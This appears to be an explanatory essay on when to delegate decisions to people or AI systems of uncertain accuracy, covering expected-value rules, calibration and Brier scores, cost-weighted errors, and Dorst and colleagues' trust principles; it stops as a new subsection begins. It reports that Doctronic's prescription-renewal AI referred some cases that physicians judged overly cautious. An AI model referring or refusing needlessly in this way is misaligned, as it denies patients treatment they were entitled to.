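# When it pays to delegate decisions to people or AI systems of uncertain accuracy

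## Deciding, consulting and delegating

Delegation means letting another party make a choice on one's behalf. A saver may delegate to a fund manager, and a company to an AI system. The *principal* holds the decision and may hand it over. The *assistant* is the person or AI system that would decide or advise. Principals usually turn to an assistant because it knows more than they do, but they seldom know how much more, and they have to decide whether delegating is worthwhile before they find out.

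### Three ways to use an assistant

A principal can decide alone, *consult* by seeing the assistant's opinion and then choosing, or *delegate* by letting the assistant choose before the principal has seen its opinion.

Retail investors can decide for themselves, consult an adviser or delegate the decision. The CCPC, Ireland's consumer and competition regulator, describes a service for each. In an execution-only service, the provider carries out the client's orders and gives no advice. In an advisory service, the provider recommends investments and the client decides. In a discretionary service, the client gives the provider full permission to buy and sell. Fees vary considerably between providers, so a comparison of these options should include the cost of help from the start.

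A medical pilot in Utah has the same structure. The company Doctronic uses an AI system there to renew prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* sets out three phases. Phase 1 is consultation, because the system gathers the patient's information and recommends for or against renewal, but a licensed practitioner must decide whether to authorise each request. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in phase 2 the company will check a sample of 10% of cases. The other 90% are delegated to the system, whose choice stands.

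Consulting and delegating differ in when the review happens. In another Utah pilot, an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician must check every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is sent. The system then prescribes unaided for another 400, and a physician reviews its choices weekly. The weekly review can expose a pattern of errors and protect later patients, but it comes too late to change a prescription the pharmacy has already filled.

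*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) draws a similar line for agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. It distinguishes five levels of autonomy. When the user is an "approver", the agent turns to the user when it reaches a failure, a high-risk state or a step that needs approval. When the user is an "observer", the user can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. The paper lists meaningless approvals as an open problem at the approver level. A practitioner who signs every recommendation without reading it has delegated the decisions, even if the arrangement is called consultation, and should expect the results of delegation.

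### Decision problems, credence and accuracy

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines a *decision problem* as a set of options, each with a payoff in every possible state of the world. Card fraud is a simple example, used in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019). A bank can approve or refuse a transaction, which is either legitimate or fraudulent. To choose well, the bank needs to know how likely fraud is and how bad it is to refuse an honest customer or to pay a thief. The paper calls supplying the likelihoods *prediction* and working out the payoffs *judgment*.

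A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The *expected value* of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by the credence that it will occur. Suppose the bank gains 2 by approving a legitimate transaction, loses 200 by approving a fraudulent one, loses 5 by refusing a legitimate one, and neither gains nor loses by refusing a fraudulent one. With a credence of 2% in fraud, approving has an expected value of 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 200 = −2.04 and refusing has an expected value of −4.90, so the bank should approve. With a credence of 5%, the expected values are −8.10 for approving and −4.75 for refusing, so it should refuse.

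The *accuracy* of yes-or-no judgements is the share that are right, and the accuracy of credences is how close they are to the truth. The accuracy of credences is often measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of statements made with that confidence that prove true. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, they happen 70% of the time.

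A well-calibrated forecaster can be less accurate than a poorly calibrated one. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A colleague who announces 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one is poorly calibrated, because it always rains after a 90% forecast, but has a much better Brier score of 0.01.

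### The basic rule

Take a single yes-or-no decision in which a right answer pays *s* and a wrong answer loses *s*, whichever way the error goes. Someone who is right with probability *p* has an expected value of

*p* × *s* − (1 − *p*) × *s* = (2*p* − 1) × *s*.

Let *p* be the principal's own accuracy and *k* the cost of delegating, such as a fee. The principal does not know the assistant's accuracy, but has a credence in each value it might take. Let *m* be the mean of those values, weighted by the credences. Delegating is then worth (2*m* − 1) × *s* − *k*, and it beats deciding alone when

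*m* − *p* > *k* / 2*s*.

The assistant's mean accuracy must exceed the principal's own by more than the cost divided by twice the stake.

Suppose a right answer gains 100 and a wrong one loses 100. The principal is right 80% of the time, so deciding alone is worth 60 on average. The principal has a credence of 0.7 that the assistant is right 95% of the time and a credence of 0.3 that it is right 50% of the time. The assistant's expected accuracy is therefore 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 81.5%, which makes delegating worth 63. The principal should delegate if it is free, but not if the fee is above 3. A fee of 5, for example, lowers the value of delegating to 58. To justify that fee, the assistant would have to be 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the principal, and its expected lead is 1.5.

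Without a fee, delegation is worthwhile only if the principal's credence that the assistant is the excellent kind exceeds two thirds. The fee of 5 raises this threshold to about 72%. A principal who is unsure whether their credence is 65% or 75% therefore can't tell which choice is better, although the wrong choice would do little harm this close to the threshold.

A principal should base the choice to delegate on the assistant's mean accuracy, not on the probability that the assistant is the better decision-maker. Suppose the principal is right 80% of the time. An assistant with an 85% chance of being right 82% of the time and a 15% chance of being right 50% of the time is very probably better than the principal, but its mean accuracy is only 77.2%, so the principal should keep the decision. An assistant with a 45% chance of always being right and a 55% chance of being right 70% of the time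 is probably worse than the principal, but its mean accuracy is 83.5%, so the principal should delegate.

### Why only the mean counts in a single decision

For a single decision of this kind, an assistant that may be either excellent or useless is worth exactly as much as one known to be right 81.5% of the time. Delegating is worth 90 if the assistant is excellent and 0 if it is useless. Weighting these values by their probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, gives 63, the same result as using the mean accuracy directly. The two results always match because expected value is linear in accuracy, so the average of the values equals the value at the average accuracy.

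Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, argues that someone who is unsure which probability function is correct, and so holds probabilities about probabilities, can reduce them to one ordinary probability for each outcome. The formula for expected utility does this by multiplying the second-order probabilities by the first-order ones. He gives the example of an even-money bet that the tenth roll of a possibly loaded die will be a two. The bet pays according to that one roll, whatever the bettor believes about the loading. Similarly, a principal who delegates one decision needs only the overall probability that the answer will be right. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013) endorses Kyburg's conclusion and further argues that even probabilities of probabilities add nothing to the representation of uncertainty.

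According to Kyburg, knowing how the die is loaded determines the bettor's belief about the tenth roll only if that roll is an ordinary one that nobody can control. Likewise, an assistant's record of 95% accuracy supports 95% confidence that it is right in the present case only if that case resembles those in the record.

The result also depends on the principal caring about expected value. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, confirm that averaging over uncertain models reduces to a single averaged model when expected value is the criterion, and show that the reduction generally fails for other criteria. One of these is expected shortfall, a standard risk measure in banking, which is the average result over a given share of outcomes, counted from the worst. In the example, the worst fifth of outcomes for an assistant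 known to be right 95% of the time contains 5 points of wrong answers and 15 of right ones, for an average of +50. For the useless assistant it contains only wrong answers, for an average of −100. Weighting the two by 0.7 and 0.3 gives +5. An assistant known to be right 81.5% of the time has the same mean accuracy, but its expected shortfall is −85. Being unsure about the assistant perversely makes it look safer, and Van Oosten and Wang prove that averaging expected shortfalls has this tendency in general.

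A principal can also dislike uncertainty about the assistant's accuracy in itself. A worst-case rule judges each option by the least favourable probabilities that the principal considers plausible. Under this rule, the assistant is treated as no better than a coin flip, worth 0, and the principal decides alone for 60. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI systems whose reliability varies from task to task, attributes a milder form of this caution to organisations in high-stakes fields. Before delegating, they want high confidence that the error is below a set limit, rather than relying on their mean estimate alone. In a single decision, if the payoffs already reflect how much the principal minds each outcome, such caution lowers the expected payoff, here by the 3 points by which free delegation beats deciding alone. It is easier to justify where many decisions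 depend on the same unknown accuracy.

### When higher accuracy means lower value

So far both kinds of error have cost the same. Now suppose that 10% of the items to be inspected are faulty, and that a missed fault costs 100 while a false alarm costs 5. The inspection could be delegated to an assistant that always answers "no fault", or to a person who is right on 80% of the faulty items and 80% of the sound ones. The table compares both with a rule that flags every item.

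| Inspector | Accuracy | Missed faults, cost per item | False alarms, cost per item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that always answers "no fault" | 90% | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Person, 80% right on both kinds | 80% | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Rule that flags every item | 10% | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The assistant has the highest accuracy but also the highest cost. Delegating to it would raise accuracy by ten points but lose 7.1 per item. Even the rule that is wrong nine times in ten costs less than half as much as the assistant.

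*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy ranks candidates in the same order as payoff if false alarms and missed cases cause equal losses, but otherwise can rank them wrongly. The paper also restates a known result, by which a calibrated decision-maker here should flag an item whenever their credence in a fault exceeds 5 / (5 + 100), or about 4.8%. Flagging everything does so well because an inspector who knows only that 10% of items are faulty is already above that threshold for every item.

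The ranking depends on how common faults are. If only 1% of items were faulty, the assistant that never reports a fault would cost 1.00 per item and the person 1.19, mostly from false alarms. Their costs are equal when about 1.2% of items are faulty. A principal therefore needs to know how often each kind of case occurs, the assistant's error rate on each kind, and the cost of each error. If the error rates are uncertain, their means are again enough for a single decision, but the principal now has to estimate two means instead of one.

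Published evaluations often omit these figures. Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify the measures in 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, ICML and FAccT, where it appeared in more than half of the papers. The Brier score was rare, although it suits a principal who does not yet know the costs of the two errors. For a decision-maker who always acts at the best threshold, it equals the expected cost averaged evenly over every possible ratio between those costs.

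The Doctronic figures show why the separation matters. Fierce Healthcare reports that over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, about 6.5% of all cases, the first reviewer asked for more information instead of approving the renewal as it stood. A second physician often sided with the system, and at least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. The system declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Physicians found 31% of the clinical escalations among these refusals overly cautious, or at most 9% of all cases.

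Adding the two kinds of disagreement together would give a doubtful renewal, which might harm a patient, the same weight as a needless referral, which mainly wastes time. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. That would probably reduce needless referrals but let through more doubtful renewals, so overall agreement with physicians could improve while the expected harm rose. The figures are also weaker evidence than an accuracy rate, since the sample was small, Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and a physician's agreement does not prove a decision right. The state has begun an independent review.

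### What the simple rule leaves out

The rule applies to one decision, but most principals who delegate hand over many at once, and these may all depend on the same unknown accuracy. The rule also assumes that the assistant pursues what the principal wants. Herrmann and colleagues observe that people routinely delegate to financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and to doctors who spend less time on their case than they would wish, because the competence is worth more than the difference in aims. The principal can't be certain of the assistant's competence or its aims. The comparison of 63 with 60 also omits consultation. A principal who sees the advice before choosing can follow it in some cases and overrule it in others, which may be worth more than either figure.

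## When to hand over every decision to an assistant who shares your aims

The basic rule covers one decision whose stakes the principal knows. But someone who signs a power of attorney hands over decisions that nobody can list in advance. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) work out what a principal must believe about an assistant for such a blanket delegation to be worthwhile. They define deferring to someone as expecting that letting them choose will do at least as well as choosing for oneself, whatever the decision problem.

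In this account, the assistant applies its own credences to the principal's payoffs, so the two can disagree about the facts but not about what is worth having. The account is also meant to cover experts that are not people, such as objective chances or a thinker's own evidence.

### How to represent uncertainty about an assistant's beliefs

A principal who delegates usually doesn't know what the assistant believes. Dorst and colleagues describe this uncertainty with a *probability frame*, a finite list of states that each specify the facts the decision depends on and the assistant's credences. A principal who has credences about the states therefore also has credences about the assistant's beliefs.

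Suppose a machine has either fault *a* or fault *b*. The principal has no idea which, but thinks the assistant will consider the true one more likely.

| True fault | Principal's credence in this state | Assistant's credence in *a* | Assistant's credence in *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| *b* | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

To value delegation, the principal takes the payoff of the option the assistant would choose in each state, weights it by their own credence in that state, and adds the results. Suppose a repair gains 1 if the fault is *a* and loses 5 if it is *b*, while leaving the machine alone gains nothing. The principal has credence 0.5 in each fault. If the fault is *a*, the assistant has credence 0.9 in *a*, so it expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from the repair and orders it. If the fault is *b*, the assistant has credence 0.2 in *a*, so it expects 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 5 = −3.8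 and leaves the machine alone. Delegating is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Acting alone, the principal would expect 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2 from the repair and do nothing, for a payoff of 0.

In the conditions below, *C*(*X*) is the principal's estimate of a quantity *X*, meaning its expected value, and *A*(*X*) is the assistant's estimate, whatever it turns out to be. A yes-or-no claim *q* counts as a quantity that equals 1 if true and 0 if false, so *C*(*q*) is the principal's credence in *q*. A vertical bar means "on learning that".

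### Reflection

The standard condition for deference in philosophy is *Reflection*. A principal who satisfies it would adopt all of the assistant's credences on learning them. In symbols, *C*(*X* | *A* = *r*) = *r*(*X*) for every quantity *X* and every set of credences *r* that the assistant might hold. In some versions, the principal learns a single credence instead of the whole set, but *Local and global deference* (2023) proves that the two versions differ only in one unusual kind of case.

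Reflection makes delegation worthwhile in every decision problem. Whatever credences *r* the assistant holds, it chooses an option that is best according to *r*. On learning that the assistant holds *r*, the principal would hold *r* too, and would agree that the chosen option is at least as good as any other option *O*. Averaging over the possible *r* gives

*C*(delegating) = Σ *C*(*A* = *r*) × *r*(option chosen under *r*) ≥ Σ *C*(*A* = *r*) × *r*(*O*) = *C*(*O*).

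Suppose a forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain on half of days and a 20% chance on the other half, and the principal would adopt either figure on hearing it. The principal's own credence in rain is then 50%. An outdoor event is worth 10 on a dry day and −10 on a wet one, and cancelling is worth 0. Deciding alone, the principal expects 0 from either option. The forecaster would cancel at 80% and go ahead at 20%, when the event's expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. The forecast is 20% on half of days, so delegating has an expected value of 3.

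### Assistants unsure of their own expertise

Reflection fails for assistants who doubt themselves. The "assistant" in a frame can be whoever fits a description, such as "the best-informed engineer on the site", and that engineer may not know that they fit it. Dorst and colleagues call an expert *modest* if it is not certain that its credences are the expert's.

*Evidence* (Dorst 2020) gives an example in which either Imani or her colleague is the expert. Imani is certain that she is the expert, while her colleague thinks they are equally likely to be. Suppose someone learns that the expert, whoever it is, has a credence of 0.5 that Imani is the expert. Under Reflection, they should adopt that credence. But Imani's credence is 1, so the expert must be the colleague, and the correct credence that Imani is the expert is 0.

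The conflict arises with every modest assistant, meaning one that gives a credence below 1 to the claim that its own credences are the expert's. A principal who learns that this claim is true must give it a credence of 1, and so can't adopt the assistant's credences unchanged.

Principals who want assistants to respond sensibly to criticism can't avoid the problem by accepting only assistants without self-doubt. Dorst argues that taking disagreement seriously requires modesty. Suppose two people with the same evidence judge which of two spoons is longer, and the first is certain what the evidence supports. If the second disagreed, the first would conclude only that the second had misread the evidence, and would have no reason to reconsider.

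Several philosophers responded by weakening Reflection. Under *New Reflection*, a principal who learns the assistant's credences adopts the credences the assistant would have after learning that it is the expert. This removes the conflict because both then reason from the same information, but it also permits delegation to an assistant who is reliably wrong.

The assistant in the machine example could instead have the opposite tendencies, giving the true fault a credence of 0.2 and the other fault 0.8, whichever fault is present. The principal is still at 50-50. If the assistant learned that its own credence in *a* was 0.2, it could infer that the fault is *a*, because it has that credence only when *a* is the fault. The principal would infer the same, so New Reflection holds. But the assistant has not learned its own credence when it makes the choice. Offered an even-money bet of 1 on which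 fault is present, it backs the wrong fault every time. Delegating is therefore worth −1, while betting on either fault without help is worth 0. Dorst and colleagues call such an assistant an anti-expert.

The original assistant, whose credence in the true fault is 0.9 when the fault is *a* and 0.8 when it is *b*, can't lower the principal's expected payoff in any decision problem. Suppose the fault is *a*, and the principal alone would choose option *O* while the assistant would choose *O*′. The expected advantage of *O*′ over *O* changes linearly with the credence in *a*. It is zero or negative at the principal's 0.5 and zero or positive at the assistant's 0.9, so it is also zero or positive at 1, which means the assistant's choice has at least as high a payoff as the principal's when the fault is *a*. The same argument works for *b*.

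This assistant is modest, and the principal doesn't satisfy Reflection, because on learning that the assistant's credence in *a* is 0.9, the principal would become certain of *a* rather than 90% confident. A condition that identifies the right assistants must therefore be weaker than Reflection and stronger than New Reflection.

### Three principles of trust

Dorst's first proposal replaces exact credences with thresholds. Under *Simple Trust*, a principal who learns that the assistant's credence in a claim is at least *t* has a credence of at least *t* as well:

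*C*(*q* | *A*(*q*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*.

The threshold avoids the problem with Imani. Learning that the expert's credence was exactly 0.5 counted against her because the only other possibility was 1. Learning that it is at least 0.5 rules out only lower values, so it gives no such reason to go below 0.5. The principle also applies to upper bounds, so if the principal learns that the assistant's credence is at most *t*, the principal's own credence is at most *t* too.

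*Trust* extends the principle to credences under a supposition. If the principal learns that *p* is true, and that the assistant's credence in *q* on the supposition of *p* is at least *t*, then the principal's credence in *q* is at least *t*. *Total Trust* extends Simple Trust in another direction, from yes-or-no claims to any quantity, such as a price, a number of deaths or the payoff of an option:

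*C*(*X* | *A*(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*.

Total trust doesn't require the principal to adopt the assistant's estimates. Levinstein and Spencer (2024), in *Bigger, Badder Bugs*, give the example of a timid forecaster of company profits, who always forecasts half the true figure. Suppose the possible forecasts are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 million, all equally likely. On learning that the forecast is exactly 1 million, the principal expects a profit of 2 million, so Reflection fails. On learning that it is at least 1 million, the principal expects 3 million, the average of 2 and 4, which is above the threshold. The expected profit is also at least as high as the threshold in every other case, so the principal totally trusts the forecaster.

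Reflection implies Total Trust, Total Trust implies Trust, and Trust implies both Simple Trust and New Reflection. None of these implications runs the other way. In *Evidence*, Dorst conjectured that Trust was strong enough to make delegation worthwhile in every decision problem. He proved this for cases where all the credences the assistant might hold come from updating one shared starting point on different evidence. Husic and Fitelson, two of his later co-authors, used computational methods to find a counterexample to the general claim.

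### A gamble that every possible expert would accept

The counterexample has three states. The gamble is worth 29 in the first, −3 in the second and −13 in the third. Declining it is worth 0.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 29 | −3 | −13 | |
| Assistant's credences in state 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.90 |
| Assistant's credences in state 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
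| Assistant's credences in state 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Principal's credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |

The principal's expected value for the gamble is 0.17 × 29 − 0.56 × 3 − 0.27 × 13 = 4.93 − 1.68 − 3.51 = −0.26. The assistant would accept the gamble in every state, because its estimate is positive whichever credences it turns out to hold. The principal therefore expects to lose 0.26 by delegating.

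Yet the principal satisfies Trust. For example, the assistant's credence in state 3 is at least 0.45 only in states 1 and 3. If the principal learns that the assistant's credence is at least that high, the principal's own credence in state 3 rises to 0.27 / (0.17 + 0.27), or about 0.61, which is above 0.45. The condition also holds for every other claim and threshold, and for credences under a supposition.

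Total Trust detects the failure because it applies directly to the gamble's payoff. The assistant estimates that payoff at 0.30 or more in all three states. The principal already knows this, so learning it leaves the principal's estimate at −0.26, whereas Total Trust requires an estimate of at least 0.30. Each of the principal's three credences lies within the range of the assistant's possible credences in that state, but no mixture of the assistant's possible opinions could produce all three together.

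### Why total trust and delegation go together

Dorst and colleagues prove that a principal totally trusts an assistant if and only if delegating is at least as good as deciding alone in every decision problem.

If total trust fails, then for some quantity *X* and threshold *t*, the principal would estimate *X* at only *s*, which is less than *t*, after learning that the assistant's estimate is at least *t*. Suppose the assistant must choose between *X* and a fixed sum *y*, where *y* lies between *s* and *t* and above any estimate lower than *t* that the assistant might have. The assistant takes *X* when its estimate is at least *t*, and takes *y* otherwise. The principal expects to receive *s* in the first case and *y* in the second. Since *s* is less than *y*, delegating is worth less than taking the fixed sum.

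Suppose that total trust holds but that, in some decision problem, the principal expects an option *O* to do better than delegating. An option's *advantage* is its payoff minus the payoff of the option the assistant would choose. The principal's estimate of *O*'s advantage is then positive, which leads to a contradiction in five steps.

1. In at least one state, the assistant's estimate of *O*'s advantage is positive too. If it were zero or less in every state, the principal's estimate would also be zero or less, by total trust.
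2. Search all the states that the principal considers possible, and all the options, for the highest advantage that the assistant ever estimates. Call that figure *t* and the option *B*. By the first step, *t* is positive.
3. In any state where the assistant estimates *B*'s advantage at *t*, *B* is the assistant's favourite option. If it preferred another one, that option's estimated advantage would be higher than *t*, but *t* is the maximum.
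4. In those states the assistant therefore chooses *B* itself. The true advantage of *B* there is zero, because insisting on *B* would change nothing.
5. On learning that the assistant's estimate of *B*'s advantage is at least *t*, the principal knows that one of those states obtains and estimates the advantage at zero. Zero is below *t*, which contradicts total trust.

A modest assistant can estimate a positive advantage for an option that it would itself choose, because it suspects that someone else is the expert and would choose differently. The proof above assumes that the assistant never has two options tied for best. Dorst and colleagues remove that assumption in an appendix, with a much longer argument.

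The theorem implies that a bookmaker can guarantee an overall loss with two sets of bets if and only if total trust fails. The principal chooses from the first set, and the assistant's credences determine the choice from the second. Each set includes the option of declining, and the loss follows from taking the best option both times.

### The link with accuracy

Most people who prefer to delegate would say they do so because they expect the assistant to be more accurate. Whether this explanation is correct depends on how one measures accuracy.

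A *scoring rule* assigns a penalty to a credence once the truth is known. The rule is *strictly proper* if everyone expects their own credence to receive a lower penalty than any other. The Brier score is strictly proper. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain who reports *r* expects a penalty of 0.7 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.3 × *r*², which is lowest, at 0.21, when *r* is 0.7. The plain distance between the credence and the outcome is not strictly proper. Under that rule, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

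According to *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance* (Levinstein 2023), a principal has Simple Trust in an assistant about a claim if and only if they expect the assistant's credence in it to be at least as accurate as their own under every strictly proper rule that meets some mild further conditions. But the counterexample shows that Simple Trust is not enough for delegation, so expecting the assistant to have more accurate credences in yes-or-no claims is not enough either, even if this holds for every such claim and every proper rule.

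Dorst and colleagues close the gap by scoring estimates of quantities as well, building on Catrin Campbell-Moore's 2020 description of all the strictly proper rules for such estimates. They prove that a principal totally trusts the assistant about a single quantity if and only if they expect the assistant's estimate of it to be at least as accurate as their own under every strictly proper rule. Together with the earlier theorem, this implies that a principal prefers to delegate to the assistant if and only if they expect the assistant's estimates of all quantities to be at least as accurate as their own by this standard.

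A principal who prefers to delegate in every decision problem must also prefer to delegate the choice of which estimates to hold, with accuracy as the payoff, because that choice is itself a decision problem. The converse requires the principal to expect the assistant to be more accurate under every strictly proper rule. In the three-state counterexample, the expected squared error for the gamble is about 194 for the principal's estimate and about 139 for the assistant's. The assistant is clearly more accurate by this common measure, even about the gamble it wrongly accepts. The ranking reverses under a rule that gives a thousand times more weight to errors between −0.1 and 0.1 than to errors elsewhere, with expected penalties of 1.082 for the principal and 1.107 for the assistant. Such a rule mainly penalises estimates on the wrong side of zero, and the side of zero determines whether to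 accept the gamble.

Overconfidence can cause losses in the same way. Dorst and colleagues describe a principal with credences of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 in three states. In states 1 and 2, the assistant has a credence of 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2. In state 3, it shares the principal's credences. The principal expects the assistant's Brier score to be at least as good as their own on every claim and better on most. For the claim that state 1 holds, the expected scores are 0.165 for the assistant and 0.24 for the principal. But on learning that the assistant is 90% confident in state 1, the principal would be only 80% confident. Consider a gamble that gains 1 in state 1 and loses 6 otherwise. The assistant accepts it only in states 1 and 2, so delegating is worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = −0.2, while declining is worth 0.

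The Brier score averages over all cost ratios, so an assistant can have the better score and still do worse at the ratio the principal faces. Some philosophers hold that the Brier score is the only reasonable measure of accuracy. If they are right, expecting an assistant to be more accurate does not guarantee that delegation is worthwhile. Dorst and colleagues treat the equivalence as some support for allowing many measures. A principal who can't predict which decisions will come up also has a practical reason to check more than one measure.

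### What the assistant's opinions must look like

The conditions so far relate the principal's opinions to the assistant's, and checking them directly would mean going through every quantity and threshold. Dorst and colleagues also prove that total trust holds exactly when two other conditions do, and these can be checked in a finite number of steps.

- The principal's credences are a weighted average of the sets of credences that the assistant might hold.
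- Each of those sets is itself a weighted average of the credences the assistant would have on learning that it is the expert, and the other sets that it thinks the expert might hold. Dorst and colleagues call such an assistant *modestly informed*.

The assistant in the machine example passes. In state *a* its credences are 0.9 and 0.1. It would be certain of *a* if it learned that it was the expert, and the other set of credences it considers possible is 0.2 and 0.8. Weights of 0.875 and 0.125 produce the right mixture, since 0.875 × 1 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.9. A similar sum works for state *b*. The principal's 50-50 credences are a mixture of the assistant's two possible sets of credences, with weights of 3/7 and 4/7. The anti-expert fails because its credence in *a* is 0.2 in state *a*, and any average of 1 and 0.8 is at least 0.8.

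An assistant can lean towards the truth and still not qualify for total trust. Dorst and colleagues compare two assistants in a case with three possible states. Whichever state is true, both assistants have a credence of 1/2 in it. In states 1 and 3, they split the remaining half evenly between the other two states. They differ only in state 2, where the first has credences of 5/16, 8/16 and 3/16 in states 1, 2 and 3, and the second has 6/16, 8/16 and 2/16. A principal who considers the three states equally likely can totally trust the first assistant, but no principal can totally trust the second.

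Suppose a gamble gains 5 points in state 1, loses 1 in state 2 and loses 10 in state 3. The second assistant estimates its value at −0.25 in state 1, +0.125 in state 2 and −4 in state 3, so it accepts the gamble only in state 2, where it loses. A principal who considers the states equally likely would lose a third of a point on average by delegating. The first assistant estimates the gamble at about −0.81 in state 2 and declines it. Shifting one sixteenth of credence between two false possibilities is therefore enough to make a fully trustworthy assistant capable of harm.

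### Objections and later work

Levinstein and Spencer raise two worries that Total Trust may be too weak. The first is that it doesn't require the principal's credence to match the average credence they expect the assistant to have. Scientists often set their credence in an outcome to the average of its possible chances, weighted by how likely each chance is to be the true one, and it seems natural to expect the same of anyone who defers. In the machine example, the principal expects the assistant's credence in *a* to be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, yet has a credence of 0.5. But matching the average would be a poor substitute for Total Trust as a condition for delegation. The anti-expert meets that condition, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, and delegating to the anti-expert loses every even-money bet.

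The second worry concerns *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each payoff level, and more likely to reach some. Levinstein and Spencer construct an example with four equally likely states and two options. The first option's payoffs across the states are 1, 2, 0 and 4, and the second's are 4, 0, 1 and 1. Only in states 1 and 2 does the assistant have credences that make the first option dominate the second. A principal who learns that the assistant has such credences will expect 1.5 from the first option and 2 from the second. The principal therefore prefers the dominated option, despite totally trusting the assistant.

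This is odd for a principal who learns about the assistant's opinion before choosing, but it does no harm to one who delegates. In the example, the assistant estimates that the first option is better in all four states and always chooses it. The principal values that option at 1.75 and the second at 1.5.

Other work applies the trust principles to objective chance, where the "assistant" is whatever fixes the true probabilities of events. Levinstein proposes a Trust Principle for chance, which permits modest chances and is stronger than the chance version of New Reflection. Levinstein and Spencer argue that if chance is a guide to life, it should always be rational to let the chances decide, and rational credences must then totally trust chance. They conclude that this requirement conflicts with Humean Supervenience, the view that the laws and chances depend entirely on the pattern of particular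 events in the world.

A coin flipped six times illustrates the conflict. On a simple Humean view, the chance of heads is the share of flips that land heads. One claim about the flips is that they land in one of two particular sequences, the first with two heads and the second with four. If they do, the claim's chance is about 2.7%. If three flips land heads, its chance is about 3.1%, but the claim is false. Anyone who learns that the chance is at least 3% can be certain that the claim is false, so even Simple Trust fails. An expert can therefore be unworthy of trust because of how its opinions are structured, even if it is careful and well informed.

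Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, applies deference to calibration. He argues that rational opinions should usually be calibrated, but with predictable exceptions, so poor calibration is often evidence of rationality. A principal who judges an assistant by its calibration record would then have to work out what record a rational assistant should have had.

### How far the theorems reach

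The proofs assume a finite number of states and an assistant with a precise credence in every claim. A finite list can be very long, so the first assumption seldom matters in practice. The second is harder to meet, because people rarely have precise credences about everything a decision might involve. The proofs also assume shared aims, and need to be extended to cover assistants who value the options differently.

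Total trust compares delegating with deciding alone and sets no minimum gain. An assistant who always agreed with the principal would qualify, but any fee would make delegating to them a loss. Consulting the assistant before deciding can also be better than either delegating or deciding alone. Suppose the principal can buy the company's profits for 1.5 million, and the timid forecaster predicts 1 million. The forecaster would decline, but a principal who had seen the forecast would know that the profits will be 2 million and would gain half a million by buying.

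The theorems also start from the principal's credences about the assistant. A principal who wrongly thinks that an anti-expert leans towards the truth can satisfy every condition for total trust and still lose money with each delegation. Satisfying the conditions shows that delegating is reasonable given the principal's beliefs, but checking whether those beliefs are accurate requires evidence about the assistant's reliability.

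The strictest requirement is that delegation be worthwhile in every possible decision problem. Dorst and colleagues acknowledge that this suits experts such as objective chance better than it suits people. Someone may trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about when to throw out old bananas. Even within the forecaster's subject, total trust fails if there is a single contrived gamble that the person would rather not delegate.

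A principal who will never face such a gamble loses nothing by delegating. In the three-state counterexample, raising the top prize from 29 to 31 changes the principal's own estimate from −0.26 to +0.08. The principal and the assistant would then both accept the gamble, although the principal still doesn't totally trust the assistant. A lack of total trust therefore means only that delegating would be a mistake for at least one possible decision. How much that matters depends on which decisions are likely to arise and how large the losses would be.

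## Trust on one subject, and reading the advice first

Most principals delegate on one subject at a time, such as the weather. *Local trust* is total trust restricted in this way. Dorst and colleagues define it relative to a question, such as how much rain will fall tomorrow, and it covers only quantities that depend entirely on the answer. For every such quantity *X* and threshold *t*,

*C*(*X* | *A*(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t* and *C*(*X* | *A*(*X*) ≤ *t*) ≤ *t*.

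Total trust needs only the first half, because it covers every quantity, including −*X*, and applying the first half to −*X* gives the second. Local trust about a single quantity needs both halves.

### An overconfident forecaster worth trusting

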